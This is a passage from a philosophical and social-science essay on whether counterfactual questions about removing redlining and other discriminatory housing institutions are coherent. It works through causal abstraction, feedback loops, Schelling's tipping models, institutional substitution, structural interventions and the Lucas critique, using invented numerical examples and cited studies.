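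Redlining shows why the choice matters. Take a Black family whose mortgage the FHA refused to insure because of the neighbourhood. If the family had been white and lived in the same house, the FHA would probably still have refused, because it also refused white applicants in such neighbourhoods. On this version of the attribute test, race made no difference. If we let the address change along with the family's race, race may have made a difference. It is more natural to ask what would have happened if having Black residents had not disqualified a neighbourhood, which is a question about the rule.

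Some theories make housing conditions part of race, so removing redlining might change the category of race as well as its effects. On a thinner view, which defines race only by appearance and ancestry, removing redlining would change only the effects.

### Structural racism as a high-level variable

Mossé and colleagues develop their method for social categories such as race and gender. What follows applies it to structural racism, with invented numbers.

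Suppose two cities each have three discriminatory housing practices: redlining, covenants and exclusionary zoning. Structural racism is "high" if at least two are in force and "low" otherwise. The outcome is the wealth a typical Black family loses. In the first city the harms add up: redlining costs the family $20,000, and the other two practices cost $5,000 each. In the second, one practice alone does no harm, but any two are enough to shut Black families out of the suburbs, which costs the family $30,000.

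| Practices in force | Structural racism | Loss in the first city | Loss in the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | High | 30 | 30 |
| Covenants and zoning | High | 10 | 30 |
| Redlining only | Low | 20 | 0 |
| None | Low | 0 | 0 |

In the first city, structural racism is a poor causal variable. Reducing it from high to low could leave a loss of 20 or no loss, depending on how it was reduced. Redlining alone, which counts as low, also does more harm than covenants and zoning together, which count as high. In the second city, every way of reducing structural racism from high to low has the same effect, so the alignment is causally consistent and it makes sense to speak of the effect of structural racism.

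The question about redlining has an answer in both cities. When all three practices are in place, removing redlining saves the family 20 in the first city and nothing in the second. We make the change in the low-level model, which has no variable for structural racism, and then use the alignment to see whether structural racism is still high. Removing redlining is therefore coherent even if redlining is part of structural racism. In the second city, the practices are interchangeable, which is why the high-level variable works well and why removing only one practice saves the family nothing.

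Asking what structural racism does while holding all three practices fixed would be a mistake, because nothing would be left to vary and structural racism would appear to have no effects. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, finds similar mistakes about what to hold fixed in philosophers' arguments that higher-level properties cannot be causes.

Causal abstraction separates the whole from its parts, but the low-level model must still be modular. If covenants would have worked differently without redlining, the model has to include that dependence.

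The alignment may also change. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann worries that researchers who sent out enough résumés under the name Jamal could alter what employers take the name to mean. Mossé and colleagues reply that an alignment can depend on how common the lower-level attributes are, but that small experiments, unlike sweeping interventions such as policy changes, can often ignore this. Abolishing the FHA's rule would have been a policy change, so anyone who applies the method to race in a world without redlining needs to explain how the category would have shifted.

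### Changing the signal

Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by changing only what a decision-maker sees. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that résumé experiments work this way. The experimenter leaves the applicant's race unchanged but uses a name the applicant would probably have had if their race had been different, then observes whether the employer calls. An ordinary intervention would cut the name's connection with race, but here the name matters only because employers still read it as information about race.

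Weinberger compares this to finding out whether authenticity raises a painting's price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value people place on authenticity is a social fact, but being authentic is different from being labelled authentic. Likewise, race can be a social status without being identical to the signals people use to recognise it.

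The method works badly when there are too many signals. After a 2016 American presidential debate, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have changed the smiling too, but people interpret almost any gesture differently depending on the speaker's sex, so it is hard to say where the changes should stop. Weinberger concludes that causal questions about race and gender work best when they concern a particular decision in a limited setting.

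Mossé and colleagues object that this approach must treat names, schools and social position as signals of race and never as parts of it, which amounts to a thin view of race. The painting example suggests a partial reply. We may not need to settle everything race consists of to learn whether one employer discriminates, though this reply is weaker for broader questions.

Weinberger treats redlining as a harder case, because lenders used an indirect proxy for race. Still, we can imagine an FHA appraiser's report that wrongly described a mixed Baltimore block as white. If the FHA would then have insured the loan, the block's racial makeup explains why it actually refused. We learn about one decision this way, but not what Baltimore would have become if the FHA had insured loans on such blocks for thirty years.

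### Doubts about changing social categories

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, are more sceptical. They argue that testing whether software is fair by imagining someone as a different race may require an incoherent theory of race. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is no race to change. Social constructionists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a category in isolation. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

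The argument is weakest where it moves from social construction to impossibility. Kohler-Hausmann describes an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Even if no one thinks royalty is biological, giving a Non-Royal a cape and stick would, as Weinberger argues, be a good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. The test would not explain why Royals have their privileges, which is Kohler-Hausmann's main concern. Causal abstraction provides another reply, since researchers can use it to build a race variable entirely from social facts.

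Giving up these counterfactuals would also mean losing a way to distinguish inequalities that group membership helps cause from those that only coincide with it. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, argue that a process discriminates against someone only if that person's chance of the same treatment would have been different in a nearby world where they belonged to another social group. Two of their examples both produce unequal results for men and women. In one, a company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. In the other, an imaginary state grants parole by age alone, and men and women there happen to differ in age. Only the first meets their condition, because sex influences height but not age. The comparison cannot show that such counterfactuals are always coherent, because it assumes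 that the causal structure stays the same when a person's group changes.

Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state which theory of race they have adopted and why, what counts as a similar world, and what they lose by turning a social category into a variable. They do not ask for a ban. One could reasonably ask the same of someone who removes redlining from a model, including whether they also remove the FHA's advice on covenants.

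Their scepticism about changing a person's race gives little support to scepticism about changing institutions. They make a counterfactual claim about history themselves when they explain social constructionism, writing that historical events, social forces and political power shaped racial categories, "all of which could have been very different". A constructionist who thinks American racial categories depend on institutions such as the FHA already accepts that those institutions could have been different, and that the categories might then have been different too.

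## What happens to the other institutions when one is removed?

When a researcher removes the FHA's lending rule from a causal model, the other mechanisms stay the same, but their outputs may change a good deal. There might be a feedback loop, in which less segregation makes Black families wealthier, and their wealth makes it easier for them to move, which reduces segregation further. Another institution might also substitute for the rule, for example if white homeowners responded by writing more covenants. A critic could cite either possibility as a reason why the question about redlining has no answer.

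### A loop between housing and wealth

Families with little wealth struggle to buy houses in good neighbourhoods, and families who can't buy there build up less wealth. Let H be the housing disadvantage of a typical Black family and W its wealth disadvantage, both in arbitrary units. Let r be 1 if there is redlining and 0 if there is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

H = r + 0.5W

W = H + 1

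Redlining directly adds 1 to housing disadvantage, and each unit of wealth disadvantage adds 0.5. The 1 in the second equation represents everything else that reduces Black families' wealth, such as lower wages.

H and W depend on each other, so we can't work out one and then the other, as we could in a chain of causes. We look for an equilibrium, a pair of values at which both equations hold, so neither value changes. Substituting the second equation into the first gives H = 1 + 0.5(H + 1), so H = 3 and W = 4.

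If r is set to 0 and wealth disadvantage (W) stays at 4, housing disadvantage (H) falls to 2. But when H is 2, the second equation gives W = 3, which reduces H further, to 1.5.

| Stage | H | W |
|---|---|---|
| With redlining | 3 | 4 |
| First round after removal | 2 | 3 |
| Second round | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Third round | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2 |

Removing redlining therefore reduces housing disadvantage by 1 if we hold wealth fixed, and by 2 if we let the feedback loop run. Both answers are definite. The smaller figure is the direct effect of redlining on housing, or roughly what a family would have noticed in the first year. The larger one also includes the effects of savings and inheritances adjusting over decades. Neither requires changing the two equations, so a feedback loop does not by itself violate modularity.

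Housing researchers face the same choice when they use small experiments to predict the effects of large policies. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, discuss Moving to Opportunity, a randomised programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods. The programme shows how a neighbourhood affects its new residents, but it was too small to show how new residents affect a neighbourhood. They warn that if a government moved families on a large scale, other residents' responses could partly or wholly undo the benefits. The FHA's rule applied nationwide, so anyone who wants to know what American cities would have been like without it needs to account for how residents and neighbourhoods would have continued to affect each other.

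The full effect of removing redlining on housing disadvantage depends heavily on the strength of the loop. If we write a in place of 0.5, the full effect is 1/(1 − a). This is about 1.1 when a is 0.1, hardly more than the direct effect, but 10 when a is 0.9. So we need to estimate how strongly housing and wealth reinforce each other before we can say much about how much redlining mattered.

### Loops that never settle

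The formula fails when a reaches 1, because the equations then require H = r + H + 1, which no value of H satisfies, with or without redlining. Housing disadvantage grows by 2 in every round with redlining and by 1 in every round without it. Since it never settles in either case, the question of what level it would have settled at without redlining has no answer.

A question about a particular date still has an answer. If we run both histories from the same starting point for ten rounds, housing disadvantage ends up 10 units lower in the one without redlining.

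Values of a above 1 are more misleading, because the equations have a solution again. When a is 2, the solution is H = −3 and W = −2 with redlining, and H = −2 and W = −1 without it. Negative disadvantage would mean that Black families were better off than white ones. A researcher who only compared the two solutions would conclude that abolishing redlining made Black families' housing worse.

But the process never reaches either solution. If it starts from H = 3 and W = 4, housing disadvantage rises to 9 and then 21 with redlining, and to 8 and then 18 without it. Both equilibria are unstable, so any departure from them grows. Redlining increases housing disadvantage in every round, although comparing the two solutions suggests that it reduces it. So before using an equilibrium to answer a counterfactual question, we need to check that the process would reach it. In this model it would if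 one extra unit of housing disadvantage produced less than one further unit after one pass through the loop.

Real disadvantage cannot grow forever. For example, no more than 100 percent of Black families can be shut out of home ownership. A model in which disadvantage grows without limit can at best describe a limited period, and is more likely a sign that the equations are wrong than that the question about redlining is incoherent.

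### Several places to settle

A loop can also have more than one stable equilibrium. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregation. Schelling (1971) imagines a single neighbourhood that everyone, Black or white, would prefer to live in. Each person has a maximum ratio of the other group to their own that they will accept. They leave if the ratio rises above that limit and return if it falls back below.

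In one version there are 100 white people and 100 Black people, with the same range of attitudes in each group. The most tolerant will accept five neighbours of the other group for each one of their own, the median person will accept two and a half, and the least tolerant will accept none. The neighbourhood has three stable outcomes: all white, all Black, or a mixture of 80 white and 80 Black residents. If at least half of each group lives there at the start, it settles into the mixture. If it starts all white, it stays all white unless more than a quarter of the Black population moves in together, because anyone who arrived alone would be too outnumbered to stay.

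Suppose the city repealed a rule that had kept Black residents out of this neighbourhood for thirty years. The neighbourhood would stay white, even though nothing now excluded anyone and 80 people from each group would have been content to share it. If the rule had never existed, and both groups had settled there in reasonable numbers from the beginning, the neighbourhood would instead have been mixed.

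In the loop between housing and wealth, unlike in Schelling's model, the long-run result doesn't depend on the starting point. With a at 0.5 and no redlining, housing disadvantage always moves towards 1. If American neighbourhoods are more like Schelling's, what happened after the *Fair Housing Act* of 1968 is poor evidence of what would have happened if the Federal Housing Administration had never adopted its racial rule in the 1930s.

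A change can even have the opposite effect to the one expected. If there are twice as many white people as Black people in Schelling's example, the stable mixture disappears, because white residents keep arriving until the Black residents leave. Limiting the number of white residents to 40 brings a stable mixture back. The same happens if the other 60 white people refuse to live with any Black neighbours, since they then stay away by choice. Making those 60 people more tolerant could therefore destroy a mixed neighbourhood.

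In a less tolerant version with 100 white people and 50 Black people, 25 of each would be content together, but their neighbourhood would attract newcomers until one group was too outnumbered to stay. It would end up all white or all Black, depending on the starting numbers and perhaps on how quickly each group moved. If a historian specified everyone's attitudes but not these details, the question would have no single answer. Adding the details would give it one, but near a threshold a small mistake in them could make that answer wrong.

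### Do American neighbourhoods tip?

The economists Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in census data from 1970 to 2000. In their model, rising demand from minority families gradually increases their share of a neighbourhood until it reaches a tipping point. Beyond that, no mixed equilibrium exists and the white residents leave. If minority demand later fell back to its old level, a mixed equilibrium would exist again, but the neighbourhood would usually carry on towards being all minority.

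Card, Mas and Rothstein estimated the minority share in each city at which growth in the white population dropped most sharply. These tipping points ranged from 5 to 20 percent and were higher in cities where white people held more tolerant views. In Chicago in the 1970s, the white population's growth rate fell by about 30 percentage points once the minority share passed 5.7 percent. In a companion study, they found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so mixed neighbourhoods are not necessarily unstable.

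Other economists read the same period differently. Easterly reports in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* that more white residents left neighbourhoods that began with a high white share than left more mixed ones, which is hard to reconcile with Schelling's account. Davis and colleagues think that the Chicago result combines several processes. In the suburbs, much of the apparent tipping came from white families moving into very white areas, and there was little white flight. In city neighbourhoods far from existing minority areas, they found no detectable tipping in the 1970s or 1980s and only a little in the 1990s. Near minority areas they found some, but less than half as much as earlier estimates. Dorn (2026), in *Price and Prejudice*, extends the earlier method to 2010 and finds that market forces amplify tipping where it occurs. White homeowners leave in greater numbers than white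 renters, and house prices fall further where more residents own their homes.

Davis and colleagues' criticism is persuasive because they separate places that earlier estimates had pooled. In the 1970s, severe white flight was over six times as likely in city neighbourhoods near minority areas as in the suburbs, but the measured tipping effect in those city neighbourhoods was only half as large. A sharp threshold therefore seems to explain little of the most drastic change. That makes counterfactuals about neighbourhoods somewhat easier to assess, since fewer of them depend on which side of a threshold a neighbourhood started on.

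History could still matter without sharp thresholds. Davis and colleagues favour a different model of Schelling's, in which people care about the race of those living nearby, including people across the boundary of their own neighbourhood. When these preferences are strong enough, their version also has several equilibria. It would explain why racial change in American cities was concentrated at the edges of existing racial clusters. But all these data begin in 1970, after Congress had outlawed redlining, so they come from cities that were already segregated and can't show how cities would have developed without the FHA's rule.

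Schelling's experiments with this second model, which used counters of two colours on a board, also suggest how much segregation could arise without any institution enforcing it. When about a third of a counter's neighbours had to match its colour, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When half had to match, the ratio rose to 4 to 1 or more. The segregation that would have remained without redlining may therefore depend heavily on fairly small differences in what white families wanted. If the FHA's warnings about falling house values helped to form those wishes, attitudes have to be a variable in the model, because they would have changed along with the lending rule.

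### From racial zoning to covenants

In a well-known example from American law, one institution appears to have replaced another. Baltimore was the first city to adopt a racial zoning ordinance, according to a history published by the Philadelphia Fed. The ordinance barred Black people from buying homes on mostly white blocks, and white people from buying on mostly Black ones. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down a similar ordinance in *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917).

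After the *Buchanan* ruling in 1917, segregationists turned to other methods. *The Metamorphoses of Racial Discrimination in American Real Estate* (2024) describes many ways local governments got around the ruling. Private owners and developers used racial covenants more, and Reed College's *Historical Context* presents the history of covenants largely as a reaction to *Buchanan*. In PBS Wisconsin's *Anne Bonds on how racially restrictive covenants emerged*, Bonds explains that covenants became much more common after 1917 and that some people called them "private zoning".

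The timing makes substitution plausible but does not show that it accounts for all the growth in covenants. Developers were already writing them into the deeds of expensive new estates soon after 1900, according to *Saving the Neighborhood* by the legal scholars Richard Brooks and Carol Rose. Only some cities had racial zoning, yet covenants spread across the country. Many would probably have appeared even if the Court had upheld the ordinances.

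St. Louis went through both stages. *Buchanan* voided the racial zoning ordinance the city adopted in 1916, and *Dress Rehearsal for Shelley* (2022) recounts how quickly local housing interests responded. Later a Black family, the Shelleys, bought a house there despite a racial covenant, and white neighbours sued to enforce it. The suit led to *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the 1948 decision that ended court enforcement of such covenants. Private owners could still make them, as EBSCO's *Shelley v. Kraemer (1948)* explains.

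The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal expected that segregation in the North would be nearly doomed if the Supreme Court ruled against covenants. Segregation survived the ruling, and by many measures it later became considerably worse (Brooks 2011). There are at least three explanations, with different implications for a history without covenants.

The historian Arnold Hirsch, whose view Brooks discusses, thought that a general housing shortage and white violence had restricted Black families far more than covenants had. If so, American cities without covenants would have looked much the same. Brooks argues instead that covenants were signals that helped white owners, and the businesses that dealt with them, coordinate to keep a neighbourhood white, even after courts stopped enforcing the covenants. On this account, *Shelley* ended court enforcement of covenants but left much of the institution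 in place, so we can learn little from what happened after 1948 about the effects of removing covenants altogether.

In *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026) propose that covenants helped determine which equilibrium a new neighbourhood settled into. Because houses last a long time and early residents influence who comes later, the pattern could have persisted without the covenants. On this view, ending enforcement in 1948 might have changed little, while a history without covenants from 1900 onwards might have been very different.

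The survival of segregation after *Shelley* fits all three accounts, so it does not show that covenants never mattered, a conclusion Brooks also cautions against. It also does not show that another institution substituted for them. Substitution requires that another institution did more because covenants could do less, and segregation could have persisted without that.

In the 1990s the legal scholar Reva Siegel described a broader pattern called preservation through transformation. When reformers discredit an unjust rule, lawmakers and judges may abandon it and then protect much of the same inequality with new rules and a more respectable justification. In Siegel's best-known example, nineteenth-century American courts stopped recognising a husband's right to beat his wife, but judges then often declined to act against violent husbands on the grounds that the law should protect the privacy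 of marriage. Siegel accepts that such reforms can make people better off, but the remaining inequality can become easier to defend because the rules behind it no longer look like the old ones.

This pattern of substitution depends on a political fight. Segregationists who have just lost a court case know what they have lost and have a strong reason to look for a replacement. If a city had never had a racial zoning ordinance, its white homeowners might not have organised in the same way. Substitution after a rule is removed is therefore only indirect evidence of what would have happened if the rule had never existed.

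### Backups and replacements

Removing one institution can be ineffective because another already produces the same effects, or because another starts to produce them only after the removal. The difference affects what a researcher can safely hold fixed.

Suppose a 10-percentage-point gap in home ownership persists as long as either the lending rule or covenants are in force. When both are in force, they are redundant, because removing only one would leave the gap unchanged.

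| Lending rule | Covenants | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | 10 |
| Gone | In force | 10 |
| In force | Gone | 10 |
| Gone | Gone | 0 |

Removing either institution alone changes nothing, and removing both closes the gap. Every row has a definite value, but the separate effects are each zero, so they do not add up to the combined effect.

Even if abolishing the lending rule alone would have left the gap at 10, it doesn't follow that the rule was harmless. Abolishing covenants alone would also have left the gap at 10, so by the same reasoning covenants were harmless too, and then nothing would explain the gap. Successive reforms can be misread in a similar way. If a city ended covenants first and the lending rule ten years later, the gap would close only after the second reform, which might then get all the credit.

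Now suppose that racial zoning is in force and nobody has written any covenants, but white owners would write them if zoning ended. A researcher who removed zoning and held covenants at zero would wrongly predict that the gap would close, when it would stay at 10. The model therefore needs an equation for how covenants respond to zoning, just as the earlier lending model needed one for suburban zoning. In the redundant case, covenants are already in force and would stay in force, so holding them fixed causes no error.

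The remaining institutions rarely replace the removed one completely, because few institutions have exactly the same effects. A covenant affects only the properties whose deeds contain it, whereas a zoning ordinance can cover a whole city. If covenants alone could have maintained only 7 points of a 10-point gap, ending zoning would have reduced the gap by 3 points.

The FHA's rule had at least two effects. It helped to keep Black families out of new suburbs, and it denied them the better terms of insured loans. Without the rule, more covenants could have kept just as many Black families out of the suburbs, but they could not have stopped the FHA from insuring loans in neighbourhoods where Black families already lived. Even if segregation had stayed the same, those families might have bought more homes and built up more wealth. The claim that another institution would have taken over is therefore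 incomplete until we know which effects that institution could have reproduced.

### The race discrimination system

In *The Race Discrimination System*, the sociologist Barbara Reskin (2012) combines feedback and substitution in a general account of American racial inequality. She argues that housing, schools, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice form a single system of discrimination. By this she means that racial disparities in all these areas favour the same group, that discrimination causes at least some of the disparity in each, and that the disparities reinforce one another.

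Reskin reviews a large body of research to support this. For example, economists have attributed a quarter to a third of the wage gap between Black and white workers to discrimination or racial hostility. Los Angeles police searched Black drivers more often than white drivers but were less likely to find weapons on them. Residential segregation connects many of these areas of life, and a prison sentence reduces a person's later chances of getting work, credit and housing.

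The system as a whole also produces what Reskin calls "über discrimination", a general tendency to see Black people as less worthy. People absorb this tendency from living among so many disparities, and it then affects how employers, teachers and officials treat Black people. Reskin compares it to the wetness of water, which neither hydrogen nor oxygen has alone.

According to Reskin, such a system is hard to change because feedback usually counteracts outside pressure, new mechanisms replace the ones reformers eliminate, and the groups that benefit defend it. Voting in the South illustrates the last two reasons. Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests, residence requirements and registration at inconvenient times to keep Black citizens from voting. When Congress or the courts banned one device, officials relied on others, so banning any single one did little to increase Black voting.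 Reskin calls the devices superficial causes. The basic cause was a white minority's monopoly of power, which it could keep only by preventing Black citizens from voting.

The voting example is the best evidence for substitution in Reskin's article. It suggests that we should expect substitution only when someone wants the old outcome badly enough to look for another way to get it and has the power to use one. Many white homeowners and suburban governments met both conditions in housing.

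Reskin's point about feedback needs qualifying, because disparities that reinforce each other undo a temporary reform but do not counteract a lasting one. In the model of housing and wealth, feedback doubled the benefit of permanently removing redlining. But if redlining disappears for one round and then returns, housing disadvantage falls from 3 to 2, then climbs back to 2.5, 2.75, and eventually 3. This fits Reskin's account of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government protected the rights of freed slaves in the South. Their lives improved, but most of the gains disappeared after the government withdrew and Southern states imposed a new system of segregation. When a lasting reform fails, substitution or a second equilibrium is a more likely explanation than reinforcement alone.

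Reskin comes close to saying that only change across the whole system can work, writing that discrimination will continue until policymakers act "more or less at once across multiple subsystems". But Reskin also recommends looking for leverage points, parts that a system needs to keep going, and suggests that residential segregation may be one. Some institutions may even be able to leave the system. The US Army banned racial discrimination from the top down and greatly reduced racial inequality in its ranks while the society around it remained unequal. This shows that one institution can change without the rest, though Reskin acknowledges that few are as isolated from their surroundings as an army.

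The claim that only system-wide change works is much more plausible if "works" means ending racial disparities than if it means reducing them. In the housing and wealth model, removing redlining alone reduces housing disadvantage from 3 to 1, and reaching 0 requires removing the other sources of wealth disadvantage too. Between 1964 and 1972 the federal government outlawed racial discrimination in several areas, and Reskin reports that gaps in earnings and education narrowed and that segregation in schools and occupations declined. Progress stalled by the end of the 1970s, which Reskin attributes partly to weak enforcement and a piecemeal approach, but hundreds of thousands of Black Americans had benefited.

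Reskin's evidence is stronger on whether these areas affect one another than on how much. Most of the studies measure a disparity in one area or a link between two, and a feedback loop with a strength of 0.1 has very different consequences from one with a strength of 0.9. Reskin admits that social scientists cannot yet solve a set of equations for the whole system, as Myrdal had hoped they one day would. This is a serious obstacle to quantifying the harm that redlining did.

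Links between institutions usually change the effect of removing one of them, sometimes doubling it and sometimes reducing it to nothing. They leave the question of what would have happened without an answer only in special cases. For example, someone might ask where a process would have settled when it never would have, or when it could have settled in several places and the question doesn't specify where it started. In both cases, adding a date or a starting point can restore an answer if the links themselves would have stayed the same.

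## Can a causal model represent a change in the structure itself?

An ordinary intervention sets a variable and leaves the links between variables alone. Removing an institution often changes the links instead. For example, if a government guaranteed mortgages for families without savings, nobody would become richer on the day the law passed, but wealth would have less effect on where people could live. A model that can only set wealth to a new value cannot represent this reform.

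In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Malinsky proposed a way to represent such changes. Social scientists often explain an outcome by a large feature of a society, such as patriarchy or its healthcare infrastructure. Malinsky reads these explanations as claims about a causal model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly one variable affects another. Good infrastructure might mean that living far from a hospital does little to raise a baby's risk of dying. If poor infrastructure explains infant deaths, then fewer babies would die if the parameter for distance were smaller, even if no family moved.

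Malinsky adds a policy variable to the model as a switch. When the switch is off, the equations describe the society researchers observed, and turning it on changes the values of some parameters. Flipping the switch is an ordinary intervention, so the proposal extends Pearl's and Woodward's methods rather than replacing them. It also fits Ross's view of policies as constraints, since a switch can limit what people's decisions achieve.

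Soon doubted that anyone could vary patriarchy independently of other variables. On Malinsky's reading, patriarchy is not another variable, so this difficulty does not arise in the same form. But patriarchy would presumably involve many parameters, and someone has to decide which values of them would mean there is no patriarchy.

Even a single link can cause trouble of this kind. Malinsky considers the equation

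Y = 0.4X1 − 1.3X2 + 0.2X1X2

and asks what Y would be if X1 had twice the effect. We could double the 0.4, the 0.2, or both. When X2 is 3, raising X1 by one unit adds 1 to Y. Doubling the 0.4 makes that 1.4, doubling the 0.2 makes it 1.6, and doubling both makes it 2. Only the last option doubles the effect at every value of X2. Each option is a different intervention with a definite result, so the question is ambiguous but not incoherent.

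### Cutting the link from wealth to housing

We can add a switch, p, to the earlier loop between housing disadvantage (H) and wealth disadvantage (W):

H = r + 0.5(1 − p)W

W = H + 1

When p is 0, these are the old equations. When p is 1, wealth no longer affects housing.

| Redlining | Link from wealth to housing | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Working | 3 | 4 |
| Gone | Working | 1 | 2 |
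| In force | Cut | 1 | 2 |
| Gone | Cut | 0 | 1 |

Cutting the link differs from an ordinary intervention on wealth. If a government gave Black families enough money to close the wealth gap and kept it closed, housing disadvantage would also fall to 1, but wealth disadvantage would be 0 instead of 2.

Cutting the link while redlining continues reduces housing disadvantage by 2, and so does abolishing redlining while the link remains. Doing both reduces it by only 3. Redlining therefore accounts for two thirds of the housing disadvantage, in the sense that two thirds would disappear without it, and the link accounts for two thirds in the same sense.

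The shares add up to more than the whole because part of the harm depends on both causes. One unit of housing disadvantage comes directly from redlining. Another comes from lower wages and other sources of wealth disadvantage, which affect housing through the link. The remaining unit arises because redlining makes families poorer, which then worsens their housing. Either reform eliminates this unit, so adding the separate effects counts it twice.

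Whichever reform came first would appear to achieve twice as much as the other. We could average over the two possible orders and give each reform 1.5 units of credit, but that is a convention, and no further evidence about cities could show that it was correct. A historian can still answer the question about redlining alone, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer as redlining's share of the total, with only one unit left for everything else.

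The effect of a partial reform is also not proportional to its size. Halving the link, from 0.5 to 0.25, reduces housing disadvantage from 3 to about 1.67, which is two thirds of the reduction from cutting it completely.

### The Lucas critique

The calculations assume that the other parameters would have kept their values. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that parameters estimated from past data often change when policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, though Ragnar Frisch had made much the same argument in 1938.

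Lucas was criticising the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The parameters in those models summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore the parameters. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical relationship in which unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Some economists inferred that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the relationship can break down. Lucas accepted that the models could forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a different policy.

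The same thing could happen in housing. The FHA's refusal to insure loans in Black neighbourhoods limited the housing a Black family could buy with its savings. Without that rule, savings would have bought more, so wealth might have had a stronger effect on housing. Suppose the parameter would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6. Housing disadvantage without redlining would then have been 1.5, and redlining's effect would have been 1.5 instead of 2. If builders had responded by building cheap houses for Black buyers, the parameter might have fallen, and the effect would have been larger than 2.

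Modularity fails in the small model because changing the lending rule also changes another mechanism. The question can still have an answer, which in the example is 1.5. The researcher who kept the old parameter got it wrong.

Many macroeconomists responded to Lucas by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policies changed. A relationship is invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of changes, and the philosopher Daniel Steel examines how this idea applies to descriptions of individuals and of whole societies. Steel also defines interventions that alter a social structure but, as Malinsky points out, gives no procedure for finding out what they would do. In housing, preferences may not stay the same when policies change, since the FHA may have helped to shape what white families wanted.

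Another reply is that parameters need not be perfectly stable to be useful. Woodward holds that invariance comes in degrees, so a relationship can support explanations over a limited period or range of changes. Economists can also investigate how much behaviour shifts after a new policy. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had attacked, did so for the 1970s and generally concluded that the combination of high inflation and high unemployment had causes other than such shifts. Someone who invokes Lucas's critique against a counterfactual about redlining should say which relationship would have changed, and roughly by how much.

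Researchers can also choose quantities that the problem affects less. Aliprantis (2015), in *Covariates and Causal Effects*, shows that direct effects are harder to establish than total effects, but using them for prediction requires weaker assumptions. Since the direct effect of redlining does not depend on the loop's strength, a historian who knew that effect could combine it with several guesses about the loop's strength and report a range.

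Wolf and McKay prove in *What Can Timeseries Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals* that, in a broad family of macroeconomic models, economists can work out the effects of a different policy rule from evidence about the existing one. This requires knowing how people respond to unexpected policy changes today and to news about future changes. The proof assumes that a rule affects people's behaviour only through what they expect policymakers to do. This is plausible for interest rates but less so for the FHA's rule, which also gave official support to the belief that Black residents made a neighbourhood a bad risk.

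Malinsky also mentions a hazard raised by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and others, that policies can set causal links so that they cancel each other out. Suppose a lending rule reduced home ownership in a neighbourhood by 10 percentage points and a local subsidy increased it by 10. A researcher looking for patterns in the data might conclude that neither mattered, and wrongly predict that abolishing the rule would change nothing.

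### Changing the penalty for late payment

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) applies the idea of changing a parameter to present-day mortgage lending. In its model, each applicant has some probability of paying on time, and a lender approves everyone whose probability is above a threshold. Paying on time raises a borrower's probability by k, and paying late lowers it by c times k. Rejected applicants' probabilities stay the same.

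If k = 0.1 and c = 2, a borrower with a 90 percent chance of paying on time improves by an average of 7 percentage points in the next round, while one with a 60 percent chance falls by an average of 2. If c is 1 instead, the weaker borrower improves by an average of 2 points, even though the lender has not changed its threshold.

Zhang and Hosoi prove that if one group starts ahead across the whole range of probabilities, no common threshold can narrow the gap between the groups' averages in the next round, as long as nobody's probability reaches 0 or 1. They therefore compare changing the threshold with two structural interventions, reducing c for everyone and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. They run the comparison for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021, using payment risks they estimated from Fannie Mae loans.

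Cutting the penalty for everyone worked best when late payment did more harm than timely payment did good and policymakers could cut the penalty substantially. If they could make only a small cut, helping Black borrowers alone was better for policymakers who cared most about the total benefit, while changing only the threshold was better for those who cared most about equality. But changing only the threshold tends to narrow the gap by making the advantaged group worse off, which Zhang and Hosoi find unattractive.

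Institutions can change the penalty. During the pandemic, for example, American programmes let struggling borrowers postpone mortgage payments. But the model is vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because it keeps a borrower's chance of paying on time in a given round fixed even when the penalty is lower. The risk estimates also use only four features of each loan, so the exercise is more useful for demonstrating how structural interventions work than for estimating the size of their effects.

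### Measuring the conditions people live in

To estimate what a structural change would do, researchers need data on the conditions it would alter. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that work on fair prediction has concentrated on people's race and sex and neglected these conditions. They define a social determinant by three requirements:

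1. It describes a shared context, such as a neighbourhood, an institution or a policy.
2. Social forces such as public investment do much to explain why it varies between contexts.
3. If it summarises a group of people, the group's boundaries do not depend on the characteristics of those people.

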